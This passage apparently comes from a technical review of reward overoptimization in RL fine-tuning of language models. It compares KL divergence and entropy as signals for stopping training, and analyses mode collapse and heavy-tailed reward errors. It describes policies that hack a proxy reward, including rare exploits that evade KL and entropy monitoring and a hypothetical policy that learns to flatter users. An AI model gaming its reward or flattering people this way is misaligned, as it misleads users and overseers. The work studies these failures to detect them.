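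When entropy and KL divergence rise together, the policy is producing text that is, on average, less likely under the reference policy. Suppose the entropy of a 50-token summary rises by 0.5 nats per token, or 25 nats in all, while KL divergence rises from zero to 15 nats. The mean surprisal under the reference policy has then risen by 40 nats. Garbled or random text would produce these figures, but repeating a few summaries would not, because that would lower entropy.

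Çağatan and Akgün attribute the instability to a difference in how the two terms respond to drift. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus does not, because it rewards a response more as the policy's probability for that response shrinks. Consistent with this, KL divergence between one update and the next kept increasing in the entropy-rewarded runs but stayed bounded in the KL-penalized ones. Lowering the limit on how far an update could change probability ratios from the default of 0.2 to 10⁻⁴ did not stabilize Pythia 2.8B.

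KL divergence did not consistently indicate overoptimization. In the 1B and 6.9B models, it grew roughly linearly without immediate harm, but similar values in the 2.8B model coincided with severe overoptimization. A KL limit chosen on the 1B model would have been too loose for the 2.8B model.

### How far the entropy bonus explains the result

Because the objective rewards entropy, a policy that learned to collect this bonus would show rising entropy even if its reward model were perfect. But the bonus may not be the whole explanation. Pythia 2.8B overoptimized at all six coefficients, including 0.01, where an extra nat of entropy per token adds only 0.01 to the reward. That is tiny compared with the proxy rewards, which Çağatan and Akgün normalized to a standard deviation of about 1. If entropy also rose at this coefficient, something besides the bonus probably contributed.

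A run with α = 0 has neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, so it would help separate the possible causes. Çağatan and Akgün tried this with Pythia 1B at the lower learning rate and got similar win rates, so the entropy bonus doesn't explain why the stable runs were stable. But they report only the run's performance, not whether its entropy rose or fell. An overoptimized run with α = 0 would be the most useful comparison, since an entropy bonus could not be the cause of any rise in entropy.

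They also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded predictable outputs, and changed nothing else in the set-up. For Pythia 1B, this prevented overoptimization at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every run with the original bonus had failed. A coefficient of 0.05 gave win rates competitive with KL-penalized training and kept KL divergence bounded. At 0.01 the term constrained the policy too little, and at 0.2 or above it stalled learning.

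The same change did not work for Pythia 2.8B. Coefficients below 0.05 stopped the proxy reward from improving, while those of 0.1 or above eventually led to overoptimization. The pattern was reversed at 1B, where larger coefficients were more conservative. The 1B result supports the view that rewarding entropy contributed to the failures. The 2.8B result shows that a policy can also overoptimize when its objective rewards low entropy, so rising entropy is unlikely to be necessary for overoptimization.

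Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, which makes the difference between model sizes hard to interpret. Oddly, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably while the one between them did not, and they acknowledge that this could be due to chance. They also used only one task and a language model as the judge. However, most of the judged summaries were written by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so a high-entropy policy did not lose merely because random sampling sometimes drew bad tokens.

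### How a KL penalty can permit collapse

A policy can also lose variety when a KL penalty is working as intended, because the optimal policy under the penalized objective can be nearly deterministic. GX-Chen and colleagues make this argument in general form, and a prompt with two good answers illustrates it.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 3% of the time, and poor answers the remaining 67%. If A and B have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their odds at 10 to 1. Lowering the penalty coefficient β removes the poor answers but doesn't correct this imbalance.

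If the rewards differ, the two answers become equally likely when B's reward exceeds A's by 2.30β, since log 10 is 2.30. For each answer to keep at least a tenth of their combined probability, B's advantage must be between about 0.1β and 4.5β. That range is 0.01 to 0.45 when β = 0.1, and 0.001 to 0.045 when β = 0.01. A learned reward model will rarely score two good answers precisely enough to stay within the smaller range. With β = 0.01, an advantage of 0.1 for B leaves A with only 0.05% of the probability.

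A tighter KL limit does not necessarily help. The table treats A and B as single responses and shows four policies that have eliminated the poor answers.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.20 | 0 |
| Always B | 3.51 | 0 |
| A and B at the original odds | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| A and B equally often | 1.66 | 0.69 |

The policy that gives both answers equally often is further from the reference policy than the one that always gives A, so a KL limit of 1.3 nats would allow only the policy that always gives A. Making B more common moves the policy further from the reference, so entropy and KL divergence rise together for a good reason.

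GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that does this deliberately. They choose a likely, high-reward response as an anchor. For every other response whose reward passes a threshold, they replace the reward with the anchor's reward plus β times the difference in log-probability between the anchor and that response under the reference policy. In the example with equal rewards, A is the anchor, and at β = 0.1 the correction adds 0.23 to B's reward. The optimal policy then divides its probability evenly, at a KL divergence of 1.66 nats.

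They tested the argument by asking a 3-billion-parameter language model for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary KL-penalized training, at coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored. With the corrected reward, many runs learned to produce both numbers almost equally often and still got the format right.

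The optimum does not fully explain this collapse. Since 1 and 2 have equal rewards, the best policy under the ordinary objective keeps their original odds. If the original model preferred 1, that policy does too, so it can't explain a run that settles on 2. Sampling noise is a likely cause. If a batch happens to contain more 1s, training can make 1 more likely, and the next batch will then contain more still. A weak KL penalty does little to reverse this. If the original odds were 3 to 1, collapsing onto 1 would add 0.29 nats of KL divergence compared with keeping those odds, which at β = 0.03 lowers the penalized reward by less than 0.01.

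The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the objective, regardless of the training algorithm. This is convincing when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the objective concentrates the policy on one answer only if the reference policy already strongly favored it, and the algorithm may cause the remaining loss of diversity.

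### Wording and meaning can change in opposite directions

Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from measuring different kinds of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user requests with two common algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and tested it on creative questions. Judged by wording alone, training made the model more varied, as a length-adjusted measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50 with GRPO and 0.51 with RLOO. But diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with both algorithms. The number of functionally distinct answers stayed at 4.0 with GRPO and fell to 3.9 with RLOO, a change well within the standard error of about 0.25.

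On the Reddit summaries, the same length-adjusted measure fell for all four models that Sun and colleagues trained, so the formula can't explain the difference. The task and the starting model are more plausible reasons. Summarizing a given post briefly leaves fewer options than answering a creative question. The summarizers also started from models that were only lightly fine-tuned and had more variety to lose, whereas earlier training may already have narrowed the chat model's wording. In both studies, however, meanings became less varied.

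Rewarding diversity directly can have the same mixed result. Sun and colleagues added rewards for low self-BLEU, for embedding distance and for entropy. On the summarization task, the distinct n-grams score was higher than with ordinary RLHF in all four models, but embedding similarity between summaries also rose in three of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distinct n-grams score rose from 0.12 to 0.14 and embedding similarity rose from 0.76 to 0.77.

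In another task, following general instructions, the curiosity bonus restored variety in wording more than variety in meaning. For the smaller Gemma model, ordinary RLHF lowered distinct n-grams from 0.19 to 0.17 and raised embedding similarity from 0.68 to 0.77. With the bonus, distinct n-grams returned to 0.19, but embedding similarity fell only to 0.73. Entropy is sensitive to wording, so it could have recovered in such a run even though the answers were still less varied in meaning.

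### Varying the strength of the penalty

If KL divergence and loss of diversity increase together, a stronger KL penalty should preserve diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested this in red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The policy, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, added a few words to a truncated film review, and a second GPT-2 model continued the text. The policy received a higher reward when a classifier scored the continuation as more toxic.

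Raising the KL penalty made the prompts more diverse, but fewer of them led to toxic text, and no setting did well on both diversity and toxicity. Hong and colleagues point out that a strong penalty makes the policy imitate the reference policy, which may be bad at red-teaming.

| Experiment | KL coefficients | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues, question answering | 0 to 0.5 | A strong penalty preserved variety at a small cost in reward |
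| Hong and colleagues, red-teaming | Above and below the default | A stronger penalty increased diversity but reduced success |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, choosing 1 or 2 | 0.001 to 0.03 | All but one run collapsed |

The amount of reward lost probably differs because the tasks differ. A general language model already gives many acceptable answers to questions, so a policy that stays close to it loses little reward. The same model rarely provokes toxic text, so a red-teaming policy has to move away from it to succeed. In support of this explanation, Mukobi and colleagues found that a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied responses when they started from an instruction-tuned model instead of the base model.

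GX-Chen and colleagues used only coefficients that were low for a reward between 0 and 1, which may explain why they saw collapse at almost every setting. Stronger penalties might have preserved more variety. But the coefficients in the table are not on the same scale, because the question-answering runs weigh the KL penalty against a supervised training loss, while the other two weigh it against a reward.

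The penalties also differ in direction. Hong and colleagues used the usual KL divergence, while Mukobi and colleagues used the other direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimal policy for this second direction. In the example with answers A and B, when β = 0.01 and the rewards are 1.1 for B, 1 for A and 0 for the poor answers, A has about 3% of the probability, compared with 0.05% under the usual KL divergence. That is still close to collapse, and they found in experiments that a weak penalty in either direction failed to preserve diversity.

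Varying the KL coefficient also can't replace measuring KL divergence, because a weaker penalty doesn't always lead to more successful optimization. When Mukobi and colleagues varied the coefficient for PPO, the average reward was −2.86 at 0, rose to −1.85 at 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. They attribute the low rewards at small coefficients to unstable training. A policy that failed to learn could have high or low KL divergence.

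The red-teaming results are also harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues evaluated prompts from all of training together, rather than checkpoint by checkpoint. A policy that changes slowly under a strong penalty generates more of those prompts while it is still close to its varied starting point. Their result therefore shows that a strong penalty produced a more diverse collection of prompts, but not how diverse the final policy was.

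They also tested adding only an entropy bonus to the usual KL penalty. The bonus slightly increased both the success rate and embedding-based diversity but left self-BLEU unchanged. It did not reproduce the failures of the Pythia runs, perhaps because the KL penalty still constrained the policy.

### When the two measures should agree

KL divergence and entropy loss rise by similar amounts as long as the mean surprisal of the policy's responses under the reference policy stays near its starting value. Researchers can check this with little extra computation, because estimating KL already requires the reference policy's log-probabilities for the sampled responses.

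KL divergence and entropy loss are most likely to agree when training is stable and uses a KL penalty, nothing rewards entropy or novelty, and responses stay about the same length. The preferred responses should also be common at the start of training. If the reward favors rare answers, or a correction deliberately makes rare answers more common, KL divergence and entropy can rise together even when nothing has gone wrong.

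KL divergence and entropy loss may also move together early in a run but stop doing so once the policy has no entropy left to lose. After the policy has settled on one response to each prompt, training can still replace that response with one that is less likely under the reference policy. KL divergence then keeps rising while entropy loss stays at its maximum.

KL divergence and entropy loss are more likely to rise together than to keep the same ratio across models. Two models can both lose entropy as KL divergence rises, but one may lose twice as much at the same KL because its reference policy was more varied or its reward model favored more predictable text. A developer who wants to use a KL limit to control entropy loss should first measure both on the same model, task and training method. If the developer wants to preserve a range of meanings, they also need to measure how much the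 outputs vary in meaning.

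## Comparing entropy with KL as a predictor of the peak

In 2022, the user leogao announced Gao and colleagues' scaling laws on an internet forum. A reader asked how much reinforcement learning reduces the entropy of a policy's output, and whether the main plot would look similar with entropy on the horizontal axis instead of KL divergence. One of the authors, who did not have the data to hand, replied that entropy typically falls roughly linearly over training, sometimes slightly faster near the start, and fluctuates more than KL divergence. The author expected the graph to look similar but noisier, and the paper's equation to fit it less well.

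This was an informed guess. The choice of KL divergence wasn't based on a comparison with entropy either. One author explained in the same discussion that they had mostly followed earlier work.

### The scaling law with entropy on the axis

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the KL distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If entropy falls linearly as well, entropy loss is proportional to d. Call the entropy loss L and write L = cd, where c is the number of nats of entropy lost per unit of d. Substituting d = L/c into the reinforcement learning law gives

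R = L(α′ − β′ log L), where α′ = (α + β log c)/c and β′ = β/c

This is the same equation with new coefficients. The peak moves from d = exp(α/β − 1) to L = c · exp(α/β − 1), and its height stays the same. With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.5 and c = 5, gold reward still peaks at 1.36, but at an entropy loss of 13.6 nats instead of at d = 2.72.

Entropy loss can stay proportional to d only until the policy runs out of entropy. With c = 5, a policy that starts with 50 nats per response reaches that point at d = 10. KL divergence minus entropy loss is the surprisal shift, which here equals d² − cd. This is negative up to a KL divergence of 25 nats and positive beyond it, so the policy would first have to favor responses that were already common under the reference policy, then move to responses rarer than the reference policy's own. This might happen in a run that first settles on typical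 answers and later drifts into strange ones, but that needs checking.

The extra noise in entropy would by itself reduce the gold reward only slightly. Under the reinforcement learning law, a run that stops at k times the peak's d keeps a fraction k(1 − log k) of the peak gold reward, whatever the values of α and β. The same formula applies to entropy loss as long as c is constant, so misreading the entropy loss by 20% in either direction still leaves about 98% of the peak gold reward. A change in c from one run to the next could reduce the reward much more.

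### Why a single run can't settle the question

KL divergence and entropy loss both increase during a typical run, so each value of either one corresponds to a single checkpoint. If gold reward peaks at step 600, with a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and an entropy loss of 13.6, then the step and both values identify the same checkpoint. A better fit when gold reward is plotted against one measure would only show that gold reward varies more smoothly with that measure. A developer needs a value from one run that also predicts the peak in the next, where gold reward is not available.

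Suppose a developer finds the peak in one run and stops the next run at the same KL divergence or the same entropy loss. The error depends on how much the peak's d differs between the runs if the developer uses KL divergence, and on how much c times the peak's d differs if they use entropy loss. If c varies independently of the peak's d, entropy loss at the peak varies more than d does in percentage terms, so KL divergence is the better predictor. Entropy loss can be the better predictor only if runs with a later peak on the KL axis also lose less entropy per unit of d.

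The table shows three invented runs that all follow the reinforcement learning law with α = 1. Run A has β = 0.5 and c = 5, and the developer uses its peak to decide when to stop the others. Run B has a better reward model (β = 0.4) and loses entropy more slowly (c = 3). Run C has the same reward model as A (β = 0.5) but loses entropy faster (c = 8).

| Run | KL at peak (nats) | Entropy loss at peak (nats) | Gold reward lost by stopping at A's KL | Gold reward lost by stopping at A's entropy loss |
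|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20.1 | 13.4 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| C | 7.4 | 21.7 | 0 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of change are plausible. A run that would otherwise peak at 7.4 nats of KL divergence would peak at 24 nats, with the same entropy loss, if it also gained 16.6 nats from reversed preferences between synonyms. These reversals leave entropy and both rewards unchanged. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. If such reversals account for most of the excess, the two methods' peaks should be closer in entropy loss than in KL divergence.

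Run C represents a change in the optimizer. When Jin and colleagues loosened one limit on the size of updates, entropy rose instead of collapsing. A developer who planned to stop at a fixed entropy loss would never stop such a run.

### A head-to-head test

To compare the two measures, a researcher would train a set of policies with a gold reward available and continue each run well past its peak. The runs should differ in random seed, reward model, policy size and algorithm. At every checkpoint, the researcher would measure gold reward, KL divergence and entropy loss on the same held-out prompts. The researcher would use some of the runs to find the typical KL divergence and entropy loss at the peak, and use those values to predict the peak in the other runs. For each measure, the researcher would find the first checkpoint in each of these other runs that reaches the predicted value, then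 subtract its gold reward from the highest gold reward in that run. If a run never reaches the predicted value, the researcher would use its last checkpoint, since a developer who planned to stop at that value would have let the run finish.

This score puts both measures on a common scale and weights each error by the gold reward it loses. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, stopping at d = 4 instead of at the peak, d = 2.72, loses 0.13 of a possible 1.36, while stopping at d = 2 loses 0.05. A correlation or a goodness-of-fit statistic would not show this difference.

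The comparison should report results separately for each kind of change. A developer who keeps the same reward model and only reruns training cares about random seeds, and the measure that best predicts the peak across seeds may be the worse one for a new algorithm. The number of training steps would also be a useful baseline. If stopping at a fixed step works as well as using either measure, there is no reason to compute KL or entropy to predict the peak.

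The test needs a lot of gold-reward data because the curve is flat near its peak. Gold reward is about 0.03 lower at a d 20% away from the peak's. If gold scores have a variance of about one, an average over 1,000 prompts, with one response each, has a standard error of about 0.03 too. The researcher could use several thousand prompts or fit a smooth curve to each run before locating its peak. Using one set of prompts to locate the peak and another to score it would avoid mistaking a checkpoint that scored high by chance for the peak.

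Gao, Coste, Rafailov, Wolf and their colleagues all studied overoptimization as a function of KL divergence, and none of them compared KL with entropy as a predictor of the peak. Someone else may have, but the evidence below is indirect.

### Accuracy as a function of entropy

The best-known equation that links entropy to performance comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 models, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and did not use a KL penalty. As training went on, they recorded the average entropy per token on training problems and the accuracy on separate test problems. Entropy fell to nearly zero in every run, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. They found that

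R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy, H is entropy per token, and a and b are fitted coefficients. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have an entropy of H, so accuracy rises in a straight line as the effective number of choices falls. With invented coefficients a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy that the law allows.

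These two coefficients were enough to fit more than 200 data points. For models in the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9% for mathematics and 1.2% for programming.

This curve can't locate a gold peak. Its slope is −a exp(H), which is never zero, so accuracy on the curve is always highest at zero entropy. Accuracy was also unlikely to fall in the experiment. Cui and colleagues chose checkable problems specifically to avoid reward hacking, and they used the same kind of check for the training reward and for testing, so the policy had no separate proxy to exploit.

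A curve of this kind can fit the early part of an overoptimized run well and still be badly wrong later. Suppose gold reward follows the reinforcement learning law with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the policy's entropy starts at 0.5 nats per token and falls by 0.05 for every unit of d. Fitting Cui and colleagues' equation to the gold reward at d = 1 and d = 2 would give a prediction of 1.88 at d = 4, where the true value is 1.23 and falling.

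Entropy also fell early, with an average of 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain coming in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the total entropy loss had occurred. If a gold peak came after step 800 in such a run, a developer would have to find it within the last 6% of the entropy range. Entropy would be much more useful as an axis if it fell linearly, as described on the forum, so how it compares with KL may differ between RLHF and training on checkable problems.

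One result does favor entropy. Cui and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, and accuracy followed the same curve against entropy each time. The table compares this result with Gao and colleagues' findings about KL divergence.

| What changes between runs | Gold reward against KL divergence | Accuracy against entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Differs greatly between PPO and best-of-n | Same curve for three algorithms |
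| Policy size | Nearly the same peak for two sizes | Coefficients change smoothly with size |
| Reward model or training data | Larger reward models give a later peak | Coefficients change with the data |
| Strength of the KL penalty | Same curve in one set-up | No comparison |

The first row supports entropy less than it appears to. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME are all policy gradient methods that differ mainly in how they estimate whether a response was better than expected, so they are much more alike than PPO and best-of-n. Cui and colleagues also did not plot the same runs against KL divergence, which might have carried over across these algorithms just as well. They warn that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data that did not come from the current policy.

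### When the same accuracy comes at a different entropy

KL-Cov, Cui and colleagues' method for countering entropy collapse, shows that accuracy is not a fixed function of entropy. It applies a KL penalty only to the tokens whose updates lower entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, entropy under KL-Cov remained more than ten times higher than under ordinary GRPO after GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher, at 40.6% compared with GRPO's 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% compared with 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

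Under the law fitted to ordinary training, accuracy should fall as entropy rises. The coefficients therefore depend on the training method, although they were the same for the first three algorithms. A developer who picked a stopping value under ordinary GRPO could not reuse it with KL-Cov.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by giving each answer an even chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. They did this with and without clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. When they trained the same model with clipping on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little. They conclude that there is no deterministic causal link between entropy and performance.

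Random rewards can help a model, and Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to improve because misplaced rewards do less harm to a model that already answers most questions correctly. They also calculate that, without clipping, random rewards tend to lower the entropy of a two-option policy if the likelier option has a probability below 82.4%, and to raise it if the probability is higher. So whether entropy rises or falls can depend on how certain the policy was at the start.

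Entropy could predict the decline without causing it, so the lack of a causal link doesn't rule it out as a stopping signal. It matters more that switching off clipping was enough to reverse the direction in which entropy changed. Random rewards also differ from a flawed reward model because they favor no particular kind of answer and give the policy no consistent error to exploit.

Developers can deliberately control entropy. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the clipping limits depend on a token's current probability. Letting unlikely tokens gain more probability raised entropy, and letting them lose more lowered it. One of their schedules makes entropy fall, rise and fall again, and they report better accuracy than with standard GRPO. The policy can then pass through the same entropy three times, and a rule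 that stops at a fixed entropy loss would end the run the first time.

### A decline when confidence is the reward

Accuracy can also rise and then fall while training pushes entropy down. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems without telling them which answers were correct. They rewarded each model for its own confidence, measured by low entropy or related quantities. For most of the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy improved for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level.

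The early gains came mostly from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning. As training continued, the model used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often mark a point where the model reconsiders an earlier step, and Zhang and colleagues think the loss of these words explains the decline in performance.

This is overoptimization with confidence as the proxy reward and checked accuracy as the gold reward. It shows that the gold reward can peak before entropy runs out, which is impossible under Cui and colleagues' equation. But it isn't good evidence that entropy would predict the peak in RLHF, because entropy loss here is essentially the proxy reward itself, whereas with a learned reward model it is a side effect. Also, not every model peaked. A version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics kept improving throughout training.

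Instruction-tuned models, which generally begin with less entropy than base models from the same family, gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' low initial entropy. If they are right, the amount of entropy left may predict the peak better than the amount lost. The two measures give the same stopping point for runs that start from the same policy, but they can differ when the starting policy changes. A test comparing KL with entropy loss should therefore also include remaining entropy.

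### A claim that low entropy leads to reward hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the most direct claim that entropy affects overoptimization. They argue that training a policy conservatively at first makes it more vulnerable to overoptimization later. In their account, a strong KL constraint reduces the policy's entropy, its responses become less varied, and the reward models disagree more about them. Further training then exploits this disagreement.

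They trained a 14-billion-parameter model using DPO with β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the gold reward. They measured damage as the total amount by which the proxy reward outran accuracy over the run. This total increased with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

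The entropy measurements give little support to the explanation. All three policies started the second phase with an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82 per token, so a difference of around 1% would have to explain why one policy suffered almost five times as much damage as another. During the second phase, entropy fell by about 0.004 in the policy with the lowest β and rose by about 0.0025 in the one with the highest β, which was the most damaged. Changes this small may well be noise.

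Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy cannot increase with β, but the proof in their appendix concludes that it cannot decrease. The proof also leaves out the reference policy's probabilities, so it covers only a uniform reference policy. For other reference policies, entropy can rise or fall as β increases.

The damage figures are also a doubtful measure of overoptimization. Sahoo and colleagues calculate the gap by dividing the proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, then subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. The gap was negative for most of training, which they interpret as the proxy overestimating performance. By their definition, though, a negative gap means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. The damage measure ignores negative gaps.

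In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, possibly because the formula divided by almost zero. The formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to each starting value, so if the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because β sets the strength of the KL penalty in the second phase as well. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with a p-value below 0.05, but they compare only three runs, and three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. They fit a curve with three coefficients to the three points and use it to recommend keeping β below 1.082. As they acknowledge, such a curve must pass through all three points, so the fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape. The three policies hardly differed in entropy,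 so the experiment leaves open whether initial entropy predicts overoptimization.

### Whether losing entropy is a fault

There is a good argument that entropy loss isn't harmful in itself, which weakens the case for treating it as a warning sign. The best response to a prompt is usually not a random one, so a good policy may rightly end up with almost no entropy. Someone who wants ten different attempts can build that into the reward, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the previous ones failed. On this view, keeping a policy close to its starting point only makes up for an incomplete reward.

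The reply is that developers may never have a reward they can trust completely, because it is hard to give reliable feedback on whether a complex answer is true. Staying near the original policy preserves some of the knowledge and values that the model learned from its pretraining text and that the reward model may lack. The strength of this argument depends on how good human feedback can become, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

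The reply supports limiting KL divergence more than preserving entropy, because entropy rose in the overoptimized Pythia runs even as the policy moved away from the original.

There is some evidence of harm that accuracy does not measure. Jin and colleagues found that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. A policy with almost no entropy gives its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, and a gold reward that only counts correct answers does not measure this.

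Whether lost variety matters also depends on how many attempts a user can make. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning, using 60 competition mathematics problems and up to 640 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded more often on the first attempt, but it was no more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, and its answers were less diverse.

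Suppose one policy always solves 60% of problems and never solves the others, while a second policy has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first policy is better with a single attempt. With ten independent attempts and a way to check them, the first still solves 60% and the second solves about 99%. A researcher who defines gold reward as success on one attempt could therefore find the peak at a much lower entropy than one who allows ten, even in the same training run. The peak would also move on the KL axis, so a stopping value for either measure applies only to the number of attempts used to find it.

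## Overoptimization that neither measure shows, and what to monitor beside them

KL divergence and entropy depend only on the probabilities that policies give to responses, so neither measures the reward model's mistakes. Suppose half of the initial policy's replies flatter the user, and the flattering replies are as varied as the plain ones. A policy that always flatters and a policy that never flatters would both have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the initial policy and an entropy loss of 0.69 nats. If the reward model scores flattery higher but people prefer plain replies, gold reward falls for the first policy and rises for the second.

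### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can sometimes gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. This can happen when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions, in which extreme values almost never occur.

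The proof constructs such a policy using a high proxy-reward threshold t, which the reference policy's response exceeds with probability q. The new policy gives responses scoring above t with probability p = c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Since each of these responses scores at least t, they add about c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly p log(p/q). Because p is proportional to 1/t and a heavy tail makes log(1/q) grow more slowly than t, the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. The gain in average proxy reward remains about c or more, and c can be any number.

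Suppose, for example, that the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Responses with rewards above t then have an average reward of 1.5t. The table uses c = 10 and an initial entropy of 50 nats per response, and assumes that a single response accounts for all the extreme scores.

| Threshold t | Extreme responses before | Extreme responses after | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy loss (nats) |
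|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.0040 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 |

Even in the first row, the policy has lost less than 1% of its entropy. If the extreme responses were as varied as ordinary ones, entropy would instead rise by 0.06 nats. Either change would be hard to notice on a plot.

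Gold reward barely changes either, because the policy still behaves normally at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that proxy reward grows without limit while true utility is no better than at the start. A run that had improved its answers before finding such an exploit could therefore lose the improvement, which they suspect is likely under a fixed KL limit. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good, and letting those answers revert leaves more of the KL limit for the exploits. This argument is informal, and they did not test it in training.

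Sampling would often miss the exploit. A batch of 1,000 responses from the policy in the second row has about a 90% chance of containing no extreme response. But when one does appear, it raises the batch's average proxy reward by at least 100, so a plot of the highest proxy reward in each batch would reveal it, using rewards already computed.

With light tails, the same construction requires much more KL divergence. If the probability q of exceeding t is e^(−t), log(1/q) equals t, and a gain of about c requires about c nats however high the threshold. For a normal distribution, log(1/q) grows with the square of t, so the same gain requires more nats as the threshold rises. If the rewards in the example were normal with the same standard deviation, 0.87, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise their average by at most 0.48, and a gain of 15 would require about 150 nats.

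Heavy tails also invalidate the formula for the tilted policy. Its normalizing sum, Z(λ), is infinite for every positive λ, so the KL-penalized objective has no best policy at any β.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters more because a sensible reference policy would not generate random strings.

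Sampling can't reach events as rare as one in a billion, so they also ran a search algorithm that alters tokens to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward. By comparison, the policy in the invented heavy-tailed example gained 15 in reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

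The evidence therefore favors light tails, at least in these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may differ. Developers can rule out the problem by bounding the reward, but this also removes any incentive to account for large differences that are real, such as a trading system's biggest gains and losses.

Ordinary overoptimization can still occur when the reward model's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is unbounded. By the covariance rule, gold reward has no peak in this case, because tilting keeps error and utility independent. The covariance between utility and proxy reward therefore equals the variance of utility, which is never negative. Since gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues'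 experiments, at least one of these conditions must not have held. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike.

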